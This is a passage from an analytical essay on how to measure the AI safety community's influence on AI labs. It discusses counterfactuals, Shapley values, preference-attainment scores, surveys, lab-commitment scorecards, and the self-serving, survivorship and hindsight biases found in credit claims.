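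The shares also depend on how an investigator divides the parties. If two government departments could each have made the request, there are three interchangeable outsiders instead of two. The champion's share rises to 3/4 and the evaluator's falls from 1/6 to 1/12, though the evaluator did the same work. Sempere finds similar shifts when he splits a government into its agencies.

Shapley values also require more knowledge of alternative histories. It is hard to defend even one judgement about what a lab would have done in different circumstances, and an investigator has to make one for every combination of parties present and absent. There are eight combinations with three parties and 1,024 with ten.

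Simple counterfactuals are better than Shapley values for testing whether an influence claim is true, as long as the claim states who is being removed. In the lab example, "the evaluator caused the policy" fails this test, while "the policy would not exist without the evaluator and the government" passes. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for dividing praise or money among the people who contributed.

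Both methods depend on getting the causes right. Suppose that the government made its request only because the evaluator had advised it to. Without the evaluator, there would have been no request and the lab would not have adopted the policy, so the evaluator's simple counterfactual impact rises from nothing to the whole policy. Its Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/2, the champion's falls to 1/2, and the government's is zero because it would not have acted without the evaluator. An investigator cannot work out from a formula which of these histories happened, and would have to find out from dated drafts and the officials concerned whether the government had the idea before it spoke to the evaluator.

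## Scoring influence across many decisions

Even a perfect account of why Anthropic adopted its first responsible scaling policy would not show how much influence the AI safety community has on the labs in general. As Dür points out, researchers who trace decisions one at a time tend to choose the most contested ones, which attract the most public attention. Pooling their studies does not help, because the studies share the same bias. Suppose outsiders asked a lab for 50 things and changed its decision on five. If three researchers each study one of those five, all three will find influence, and their readers may conclude that the outsiders usually succeed, when in fact they succeeded 10% of the time.

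Researchers also struggle to judge from one case how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' lobby that fought off a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study concluded that the lobby was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a lobby that got what it wanted could well count as highly influential. To settle such disputes, researchers need to score many decisions in the same way. The two main methods are asking people who they think has influence and comparing what a group wanted with what it got.

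### Asking people who has influence

Researchers measure attributed influence by surveying the groups themselves, their peers or expert observers, then averaging the ratings or counting how often respondents name each group. Dür describes a method that combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's process tracing.

Ratings can cover private channels that leave no documents, but raters have reasons to overstate or understate influence. In European trade policy, Dür and De Bièvre found that non-governmental organisations complained of having little influence compared with business, while business lobbyists complained of having little compared with NGOs. Similarly, a safety non-profit has reason to claim influence over the labs when it is raising money, and to deny it when politicians are accusing it of running them. Experts have less at stake,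 but they may generalise from one famous case or repeat what they have read. If an expert knows about Altman's firing only from press articles, their rating adds little to those articles.

Peers also cannot credit work they never see. Someone who writes a bestseller about human extinction will probably get more mentions than an evaluator who confidentially rewrites two paragraphs of a lab's draft policy, even if only the evaluator changed what the lab did.

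### Three measures of the same groups

Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, tested how far the usual measures agree. They invited 680 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy to take a survey and got 312 usable responses. They measured each organisation's influence in three ways:

- **Self-rating.** Respondents rated their own organisation's influence on a six-point scale, from none to very strong.
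- **Reputation.** Respondents listed the organisations they considered influential, and the researchers counted the mentions, leaving out any organisation that named itself.
- **Preference attainment.** The researchers took 44 questions from two government consultations and checked whether parliament's final bill matched each organisation's answer.

The organisations did well on the third measure, preference attainment, since 61% of their answers matched the outcome. But more than half of them got no mentions, while the most famous got 118. Self-ratings and reputation agreed modestly. Reputation and preference attainment showed no common trend, so a list of the most influential groups based on reputation would have been very different from one based on the bills.

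The measures even gave conflicting results on money. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves higher and got more mentions, but they were slightly less likely to get what they asked for. By the study's estimates, the position of a non-business group in the lowest of seven budget bands would match the outcome on a typical question about 68% of the time, compared with about 61% for one in the highest band.

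Oeri and colleagues suggest that rich organisations may have shaped the bills before the consultation. If the first draft already gave them most of what they wanted, parliament could only take things away. Alternatively, rich organisations may have spent more on public campaigns, which hurt their chances. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It offers a little evidence that reputation depends on visibility. Media appearances helped to explain why organisations with bigger budgets had better reputations, but serving on official working groups, which the public seldom notices, did not. Working groups did help to explain why these organisations rated themselves higher, while media appearances did not, although the media result only just missed statistical significance and was significant when the researchers calculated it differently.

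Oeri and colleagues found it reassuring that self-ratings agreed with reputation, but both measure perceptions. If everyone in Swiss energy policy assumes that money buys influence, a rich organisation and its peers will both overrate its influence.

### What Open Philanthropy's surveys measured

The most detailed surveys of what people in the AI safety community say influenced them are about careers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take one such survey, and 217 responded. Most of those invited worked, or wanted to work, on risks to humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the respondents would rate.

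Respondents first named, without prompting, the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups from a list. Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into points: 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative values for harm. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the score was the average, (−1 + 3)/2, or 1 point. When a respondent named a programme run jointly by two organisations, each usually got half the credit.

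The funder also weighted each respondent by its advisers' estimate of how valuable that person's career would be. A respondent with a weight of 200 counted as much as ten with a weight of 20. The weights raised OpenAI's scores substantially, because its employees tended to get high weights and to rate their employer highly.

How the funder asked the question also made a large difference. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, since it had run the survey and could see who gave each answer. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation or book as a top factor and then preferring a different one once they saw the list.

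Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, used the unprompted measure to divide up the credit that respondents gave to four categories. Organisations received roughly 40%, particular people 30%, writings 15% and groups 10%. Most of the factors respondents named, such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind, were outside these categories.

The funder repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people, including employees of AI labs. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya, who works on the team that makes these grants, reports that 60% named among their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%). Asya cites the result to encourage more people to do capacity-building work.

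The surveys are good evidence that the programmes affected many of these people's careers, but they don't show what happened at the labs afterwards. A student group may have led an engineer to Anthropic, where she has no say over when to release a model. We also can't use the 60% to estimate how many lab employees owe their careers to the community, because the funder invited people it already considered promising.

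A survey about company decisions would have to name a specific decision, such as delaying a release, and ask everyone who took part in it, including those who opposed it, what changed their minds. It should ask this before showing them any list of outside groups, and an organisation with no grants to justify should run it.

### Measuring how far a lab moved

Preference attainment does not depend on anyone's opinion of who mattered. Oeri and colleagues used a yes-or-no version. A finer version places the group's wish, the outcome, and the fallback (what would have happened without the group) on a scale.

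Suppose outsiders want a lab to give independent testers 10 weeks with each new model before release. The lab would allow 2 weeks without their influence, but it ends up allowing 6.

score = (outcome − fallback) / (wish − fallback) = (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

The lab moved half the distance to what the outsiders asked for. A score of 1 would mean they got everything they asked for, 0 would mean the lab didn't move, and a negative score would mean it moved away from them.

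A yes-or-no score doesn't include a fallback, so it rises whenever a lab already agreed with the outsiders. If the lab had always planned to allow 10 weeks, the outsiders would get full credit for a decision they didn't affect. The formula would give 0/0, which is correctly undefined because there was no distance for the lab to move.

But the formula also gives a wrong score if the scorer chooses the wrong fallback. In every row of this table, the outcome is 6 weeks and the wish is 10 weeks.

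| What the scorer uses as the fallback | Weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A sales team's proposal to end outside testing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Last year's practice | 2 | 0.5 |
| The lab's own draft plan | 5 | 0.2 |
| The minimum under a new law | 6 | 0 |
| An earlier promise by the lab | 7 | −0.33 |

The fallback is what the lab would have done without the outsider's influence, so finding it takes the same evidence about rival causes and comparable companies as any other counterfactual claim. Scorers will be tempted to use last year's practice because it is the easiest to find. But if the lab was going to allow 6 weeks anyway because of the law, the true score is 0, even if last year's practice was different.

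A draft can also be a misleading fallback, because outsiders may have helped write it. The political scientists Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz scored lobbying on 15 European proposals by measuring how far each government moved from its lead ministry's initial position. On many issues, no group had contested that position. Dür suggests that ministries may have already taken the groups' demands into account, or that officials and groups agreed from the start.

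Anthropic's policy history shows how large this error can be. Someone who took the version published in September 2023 as the fallback would miss the Alignment Research Center's earlier advice. They would see only that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and would give a negative score to the people who had probably suggested that promise.

The score also depends on how much the outsiders asked for. If they got 6 weeks, they would score 0.25 after asking for 18 but 1 after asking for 6. The lab moved by 4 weeks in each case, so a scorer should report the movement alongside the fraction. Otherwise groups that ask for little will look powerful. Dür describes a related method, which compares actors in pairs and favours the one whose position was closer to the outcome. When its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored substantially lower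 than the European Union and Japan. Dür thinks this may be because the method penalises extreme positions and ignores how far each country pulled the result.

A group's average success rate can hide whether it won the issues it cared about. A group that wins on only 20% of its issues may still have won every one that mattered to it. With AI labs, a group is at least as likely to win most of its issues but lose the ones that mattered, because labs can grant many small requests and refuse the few that would slow them down.

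### Has anyone kept score of the labs?

Scoring the labs fairly requires a dated list of requests, because otherwise people remember the ones that succeeded. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provides a good one. Its survey, run between 26 April and 8 May 2023, asked experts from labs, universities and civil society whether labs should adopt each of 50 practices. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. For seven of the practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, 98% agreed. The practices with the least support included notifying other labs, letting labs scrutinise each other and avoiding sudden jumps in capability.

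Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 50 practices each lab has since adopted. Such a count would be easy to misread because the list includes practices that labs wanted to adopt anyway. Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what labs were already doing or planning. Lab staff also agreed with the practices most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

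The table sorts a few of the practices by where labs stood in 2023 and compares them with comments in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

| Practice | Position in May 2023 | Comments in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Some labs already ran them | Solid at Anthropic; large gaps at xAI |
| Outside audits of models | At least one lab planned them | Strong external testing at OpenAI |
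| Outside audits of governance | A proposal in the research literature | Anthropic has committed to third-party audits; Google DeepMind and Meta still need them |

Of the three practices, only the third was clearly new to the labs, so it is the best test of influence. But even there, regulation could also explain anything a company adopted after 2024.

#### A tally of the White House commitments

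*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides all eight commitments that companies made to the US government from July 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple met 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

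These scores depend on choices that anyone making a similar tally would face. Companies got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound even if they made no models that produce them. A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, and secrecy is sensible for some kinds of security. Two people scored each item independently and agreed only 76% of the time, so the whole team settled the rest.

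The scores measure what companies did after making the commitments, and Wang and colleagues do not treat them as a measure of what the commitments changed. They want companies to disclose whether the commitments changed their actions. The formula's result depends on what a company would have done anyway. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators. If it would have met 15 without the commitments, it closed (25 − 15) / (30 − 15), or 67%, of the gap to meeting all 30. If it would have met 22, it closed 38% of the gap.

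#### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute's index is more current, and it covers requests that matter more to people worried about catastrophe. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future systems.

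Seven reviewers read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded the areas they knew, weighting each indicator as they thought right, so the index's grades don't measure the share of requests a company met. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which supported the employees' letter of July 2026. The index is therefore a good guide to what safety advocates want, but a less neutral measure of how much of it they have got.

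Changes in the grades also need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the institute had also added a new reviewer and two indicators, one on military use and one on serious incidents, so OpenAI's grade could have fallen even if its conduct hadn't changed.

#### Which costly requests did the labs refuse?

The clearest case is pausing, where four companies have retreated from their earlier pledges. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, this support depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. No company has promised to go first, so the labs have accepted the request in a form that does not require them to act until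 their competitors agree.

Labs have also kept the final say over releases. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' consent. The institute recommends changing both. These recommendations are unmet, but calling them refused would require evidence that the companies considered and rejected them.

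Outsiders have thus had more success with requests for testing and publishing than with requests that would let someone else stop a lab. This pattern fits the history of Anthropic's policy, but the evidence for it is a handful of requests that the institute chose to highlight.

### How to make the missing tally

An investigator could score the 50 practices from 2023 at each of the five companies that Schuett and colleagues named as labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Scoring each practice as of May 2023 and again as of today would take 500 judgements, about as many as the 480 that Wang and colleagues made.

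1. Keep the original wording, and note whether each practice came from a lab or from outside.
2. Ask people who have worked at labs to rate how much each practice would cost in money, delay and loss of control. They should do this before seeing which ones the labs adopted.
3. Have two people score each practice separately at both dates, citing a document each time and recording promises separately from evidence of conduct.
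4. Mark the practices that a lab had already planned in May 2023 or that a law now requires.
5. Publish every score, including the ones on which the scorers disagreed.

Suppose a lab followed 20 of the 50 practices in 2023 and follows 38 now. It meets 76% of the experts' requests, but it moved only (38 − 20) / (50 − 20), or 60%, of the available distance. If it had already planned 10 of the 18 new practices, the fallback rises to 30 and the score falls to 8/20, or 40%. If a law would have forced it to adopt another six, the fallback is 36 and the score is 2/14, or 14%.

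The cost ratings could change the interpretation again. The same lab might have adopted 36 of the 40 cheapest practices (90%) but only two of the 10 most expensive (20%). The overall adoption rate of 76% would not show this difference.

Even the 14% could not be credited to the AI safety community alone, since journalists, customers and the lab's own staff might have pushed for the same two practices. Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because evidence is often missing, and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends using them together. The tally would make that easier, because an investigator could draw ten practices from it at random, some adopted and some not, and trace how the lab decided on each. With a random sample, unlike any number of famous cases, the share in which outsiders made a difference would be a rough estimate of their influence over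 the whole list.

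## Biases in accounts of impact

Most influence claims come from people with a reason to want them believed. Community members hope their years of work mattered, fundraisers need donors to think so, and critics are looking for someone to blame. Many of these people are sincere, but they tend to make the same few errors, some of which psychologists have measured.

### Counting only the ideas that won

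Survivorship bias is the error of looking only at ideas that were adopted and ignoring those that were not. Suppose outsiders make 100 proposals to a lab, and the lab adopts ten, including four it would have adopted anyway. A historian who works backwards from the lab's published policies will find those ten and credit outsiders with ten successes. In fact, the lab adopted only 10% of the proposals, and they changed six of its decisions.

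A history that covers only successful proposals can also mislead people about which methods work. Suppose outsiders pitched 100 proposals to a lab, 80 of them over private dinners, and the lab adopted eight of the dinner proposals and two of the other 20. The adoption rate was 10% in both cases, but a history of the ten successes would make dinners look like the key to success because eight of the ten were pitched that way.

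People, as well as ideas, can disappear from the record. Suppose 50 people tried to influence labs and 20 succeeded. Years later, 18 of those 20 still work in the field, but only six of the 30 who failed do. An interviewer who talks to all 24 people still in the field would find a success rate of 75%, when the true rate is 40%.

Something like this may have happened when Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, closed an office in Berkeley in March 2023. Between 500 and 600 people had used the office since August 2021, many of them working on risks from AI. Before it closed, Ben Pace of Lightcone interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other people. He learned of good effects he hadn't known about and became more hopeful about such projects. But he had interviewed people whom the closure would affect. His colleague Oliver Habryka wrote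 that many people Habryka had once considered promising now felt an urge to stay away from the community. Those people might have told Pace something different.

Departures can also bias an account in the other direction, because former members with a grievance are often the most willing to talk to journalists. An investigator should get an old membership list and contact a random sample of the people on it.

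### Why claims of credit add up to more than 100%

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that flatter oneself or one's group. People who exaggerate their share of joint work may be doing this, but they may also just notice and remember their own work more than other people's. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, calls this second tendency egocentrism and distinguishes it from egotism, which leads people to inflate their claims for money or status.

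In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much each contributed to household activities such as shopping and child care. The couples' claims added up to 103% on average, a small excess. Spouses also overestimated their share of starting arguments and messing up the house, even though these reflect badly on them. Ross and Sicoly found a similar pattern among basketball players, who mostly described something their own team had done when asked about the turning point of a game.

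In *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested whether the excess grows with group size. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute, then estimated what percentage of the team's squeezes were theirs. On average, the estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and almost 114% in teams of six.

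Half of the teams had to estimate each teammate's share before their own. In the six-person teams that skipped this step, members' claimed shares added up to 122.8%, which implies a total of roughly 105% for six-person teams that did it. The task was squeezing a handgrip, which matters to few people's self-esteem, so forgetting about teammates explains the overclaiming better than vanity does.

The excess was much larger where nobody could count the contributions. Co-authors on psychology articles claimed a total of 205% in groups of three and 261% in groups of six. These figures rely partly on imputed claims for first authors, and an earlier analysis of the same survey gave an average of 140%, so the rise with group size is more reliable than the exact totals. In another experiment, 1,962 online panelists recalled groups they had belonged to. Claims by members of large groups who considered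 only their own work implied a total of nearly 236%.

Many people contribute to a lab's safety policy and nothing records how much each one did, so it is more like a journal article than a handgrip contest. Many others contribute indirectly, such as funders, conference hosts and people who run forums, and this seems to make over-claiming worse. In an experiment that Schroeder describes, the shares claimed by groups of three workers added up to about 110%, while those claimed by groups of two workers and a manager added up to 120%.

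If ten contributors to a policy each sincerely claimed 20% of the credit, their claims would add up to 200%, and nobody could tell from the claims alone whose were too high. An investigator could divide the credit using Shapley values, but the calculation would still depend on the same ten people's memories.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might overtake humanity, is a real example. The AI Futures team published it in April 2025, and Lightcone built the website. In a fundraising post that December, Lightcone claimed about 30% of the credit and gave the rest to the AI Futures team and the blogger Scott Alexander. According to a footnote in the post, the AI Futures team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which leaves 85% for everyone else. Together, the two sides' claims for themselves add up to about 115%.

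### Remembering the right predictions

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known 19th-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people gave that ending a higher probability than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

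A forum with thousands of posts is prone to this bias because it will contain opposite forecasts, and readers later remember whichever one came true. For example, Lightcone counts LessWrong's early interest in deep learning, which uses large neural networks, among the insights that proved valuable, but it also lists "neural nets not promising" among the site's worst predictions. Both descriptions can be accurate. Scoring the predictions that readers rated most highly in a given year would be fairer.

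A correct warning is also weak evidence of influence if many other people gave it. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic asked how many ideas in a recent book on AI extinction risk were not already in films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

Hindsight can also make outsiders' influence seem too small. Now that most frontier labs have safety frameworks, people may assume the labs would have written them anyway. Someone who tried to persuade a reluctant executive in early 2023 might remember the outcome as much less certain.

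### What the community offers as evidence

In late 2023, a newcomer to LessWrong asked whether anyone with real control over AI followed the site. The answers to *Does LessWrong make a difference when it comes to AI?* were mostly anecdotes about contact with people in the field and uptake of the site's ideas. Charlie Steiner pointed out that news coverage of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sometimes drawn on a LessWrong post, and that it was hard not to talk to people like Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI. Someone else cited a theory of language models that first appeared on the site and later featured in a *Nature* paper. They thought the site had often influenced people's decisions to work on safety at the labs, but didn't know whether anyone could track that well.

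None of the answers identified a lab decision that would have been different without the site, and none discussed harm. Seth Herd argued that good ideas spread, so a post's ideas can reach a lab even if nobody there reads it. That is quite possible, but it also means that low readership could never count as evidence against the claim. Because the newcomer asked on LessWrong, people who had left or had never found it useful were unlikely to reply.

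In its December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone makes the much bolder claim that leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies "have clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". Lightcone gives its evidence in a footnote. Shane Legg of DeepMind was an early poster and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky for his decision to work on artificial general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever attended a rationality workshop in 2015. Elon Musk was influenced by a book, *Superintelligence*, that drew on the site's ideas. Many of Anthropic's leaders read LessWrong or write for it.

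Legg's acknowledgement is the best evidence of these because it comes from the person who did the borrowing. The rest show only contact, and the link to Musk goes through another author. Habryka, who wrote the post, says it is tricky to establish whether the site improves people's judgement but relatively easy to see whether important people read it. He then mostly presents evidence that important people read it. He also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the UK's 2023 AI summit, saying that the risks people in China wanted to discuss closely resembled those in a LessWrong post. But Clifford said in the same interview that he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal.

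Putting a dollar value on attention doesn't establish its impact either. Lightcone estimates that buying *AI 2027*'s ten million page views through advertising would have cost about $20 million, whereas selling ads on those pages would have earned about $20,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither depends on whether a reader did anything differently.

Habryka is unusually open about the possibility of harm. He writes that it is "certainly not obvious" that the attention *AI 2027* received did any good, and he quotes people who advise against donating. But his cost-effectiveness estimates assume that the ideas Lightcone spread will improve the world. If those ideas made things worse, more readers would mean more damage but would still raise the estimates.

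Accounts of smaller successes leave out different information. *Regranting in 2026*, another fundraising post, describes a $7,200 grant from October 2023 that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first officially commissioned evaluations of the welfare of frontier models. The post gives a plausible counterfactual, that Long would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. But he was already a leading expert with links to the labs, so he might have founded Eleos a few months later without the money. Donors would also need to know how many similar grants achieved nothing.

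Some organisations promise influence in advance. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that a larger budget for fellowships and events "will make sure that our ideas lead to real changes in AI development". The research group supports its appeal with testimonials and endorsements from two funders. This support may show that well-informed people like the work. To test the promise, however, a donor would need to know which changes Forethought expects, at which company and by when.

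### Is a confession more credible than a boast?

Some members of the community say its influence was large and harmful. In messages explaining why Lightcone was closing its office, Habryka wrote that the community's ideas had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He also believed the community had considerably sped up AI. Besides his argument about training from human feedback, he said warnings about powerful AI had made more people want to build it.

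He had an obvious reason not to say this. He had spent almost a decade building up the community, and he relied on donors who supported it. He also acted on his doubts by closing an office that cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors' time. All this is good evidence that he was sincere.

It is much weaker evidence that he was right about the size of the effect. Claiming that one's friends helped to create three of the world's most important companies still makes them sound important. People can also exaggerate their part in bad outcomes, as the spouses in Ross and Sicoly's study did when they over-claimed responsibility for arguments and mess. Habryka suggested that part of his gloom might come from feeling alienated as the community became more professional.

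He offered little evidence for the size of the speed-up, and readers' guesses varied widely. One commenter thought that without the community, AI as capable as humans would arrive less than four years later, because cheaper chips would let latecomers catch up. Another put the speed-up at about five years, and a third had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years. Someone else listed researchers who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sutskever and Demis Hassabis.

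The commenters also sometimes differed on whom they counted. In another argument under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader suspected that two estimates differed partly because only one of them counted most of Anthropic's capabilities researchers as part of the field. Anyone who counts all of Anthropic's staff as part of the community will conclude that the community has had a huge effect on AI.

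Habryka also noted that people worried about advanced AI seemed to have produced a very large share of the progress towards it. He took this as a sign of counterfactual impact, but acknowledged that it could also be explained by the community attracting intelligent people who are open to strange ideas. Such people might have built the same systems without hearing the community's arguments.

Habryka cited the labs' links to LessWrong as a reason for regret in 2023 and as part of an appeal for money in 2025. This is not dishonest, since he expressed doubts both times and a person can regret some effects of a project while valuing others. But both arguments were stronger if the community's influence was large. A confession should therefore make us more confident that the speaker believes there was harm, but only slightly more confident about how much influence there was.

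### Critics who see coordination everywhere

Opponents of the community have their own reasons to exaggerate its power. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the labs were gambling with human survival. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of such fears, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the resignation was part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy".

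Goertzel gives four main reasons. Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip at this point". The careers charity 80,000 Hours has long advised people to join labs and change them from within. The resignation also attracted enormous attention, which he thinks was probably not a coincidence.

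The first two reasons support a narrower claim, that Coxon was worried about AI before he worked at a lab. This corrects accounts in which he became alarmed only after seeing the technology there. But people who already fear AI are the most likely to apply for scholarships on the subject, and a charity's public advice to thousands of readers doesn't show that anyone planned Coxon's resignation. Goertzel cites no message, draft or witness showing that anyone helped Coxon choose the date. By Goertzel's own account, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which was an expensive choice if he was free to choose the date.

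The timing argument also suffers from hindsight and survivorship bias. More than 100 million people read Coxon's post within a day, so it now looks like the work of experts. To test the argument, Goertzel could list everyone with a similar background who has left a lab and count how many the public ignored. Wang's charge that effective altruists planned the campaign to slow AI down in advance needs the same check.

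The Trump administration had a political reason to attack the effective altruism movement. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies also set out to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism".

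Forlini reports that the administration wanted to prevent regulation, partly because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. Officials who attribute fear of AI to a small, odd movement can dismiss it without answering the arguments. But in a Politico poll she cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The movement may have helped to spread that view, but far more people hold it than belong to the movement.

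Critics on the left may reverse the direction of influence. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build. If so, its ideas changed much less than admirers or conservatives believe. Evidence of what particular founders wanted before they met effective altruists would help test this.

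The community's fundraisers and its enemies both gain from saying that it is powerful, and they often use the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. For example, Goertzel's "playbook" is 80,000 Hours' own career advice, which describes what the charity hoped its readers would achieve.

### Companies that take the credit

Companies often have reasons to present decisions as their own. A chief executive looks more capable if a policy came from inside the company, and in 2026 acknowledging anyone linked with effective altruism could attract political attacks. Some organisations already distance themselves from the community. When Lightcone was hired to build the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party, it had to print a disclaimer saying that this implied no support for Lightcone's other activities or philosophical views.

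A company can also understate outside help without meaning to. If 30 employees work on a policy, each will remember their own drafts and meetings best and can easily forget the outsider who commented on an early version. Anthropic's 2023 acknowledgement of ARC is valuable partly because the company wrote it into the policy itself, while the people involved still remembered who had suggested what.

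A lab facing criticism may instead exaggerate how much it listened to independent experts, because consultation makes a policy look more responsible. An investigator should ask which of the experts' recommendations the lab didn't follow.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest and best-tested remedy is to have people write down everyone else's contributions before estimating their own. In the study of journal authors, this reduced the total for six-author groups from 261% to 220%. Some of that drop might have come from people realising that the shares must add up to 100%, so Schroeder and colleagues also had some business students just list the members of their study group. Even this reduced over-claiming, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Teams Overinflate Their Contributions*. It takes a few minutes, but it can't help people who don't know who else was involved, and it won't stop deliberate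 exaggeration.

A non-profit could address both survivorship and hindsight bias by keeping an influence log. Each time it approaches a lab, it would record the date, its request, the lab's reply and anything the lab was already planning. It would also estimate the chance that the lab will act, with and without its help. For example, it might estimate a 30% chance that a lab will publish a testing policy by September, and a 20% chance if the non-profit does nothing. The log would include failed requests as well as successful ones, giving an adoption scorecard the complete list it needs.

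Nobody appears to have tested such logs on non-profits that lobby AI labs, but evidence from medicine suggests that writing things down beforehand matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found that the treatment helped, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, after researchers had begun registering their main outcome in advance. Other things had also changed by then, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

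A log takes staff time, and a court could order its release. Lab employees might say less if they knew that someone was recording their conversations. Publishing a forecast about a lab may also reveal a private conversation, so a non-profit could instead give the forecast to a trusted third party to publish later. The forecast also has to be difficult enough that getting it right is informative, and METR's prediction about scaling policies was too easy.

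Publishing a list of failures shows readers the missing 90 proposals. An organisation may choose only small, forgivable mistakes, so the list should come straight from the log. A group that publishes an honest list will look worse than competitors that publish nothing, and its enemies will quote the list. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every group they support to publish one.

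Evaluators with no stake are useful because people are poor judges of their own bias. *The Bias Blind Spot*, by Pronin, Lin and Ross, found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Telling fundraisers about self-serving bias may therefore achieve little, since they will probably think it applies to other people. But independent evaluators cost money, may lack access to private conversations and are hard to find in such a small field. Lightcone says that independent evaluation is rare in AI safety, and one of the warmest endorsements it quotes comes from a board member of its former parent organisation, who disclosed the conflict.

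Opponents will look for weaknesses in an account of impact that friends overlook. Lightcone quotes a critic who objected that its estimates treated more activity on LessWrong as good in itself, when the site might be drawing writers away from their own blogs. Testing this objection would require finding out where those writers would otherwise have published. Habryka's challenge to Paul Christiano over training from human feedback also exposed a disagreement about counterfactuals.

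Reviews of this kind are slow, and a hostile reviewer may exaggerate or leak what they read. The organisation should be able to publish a reply, and before the review starts, both sides should agree on which evidence would change their minds.
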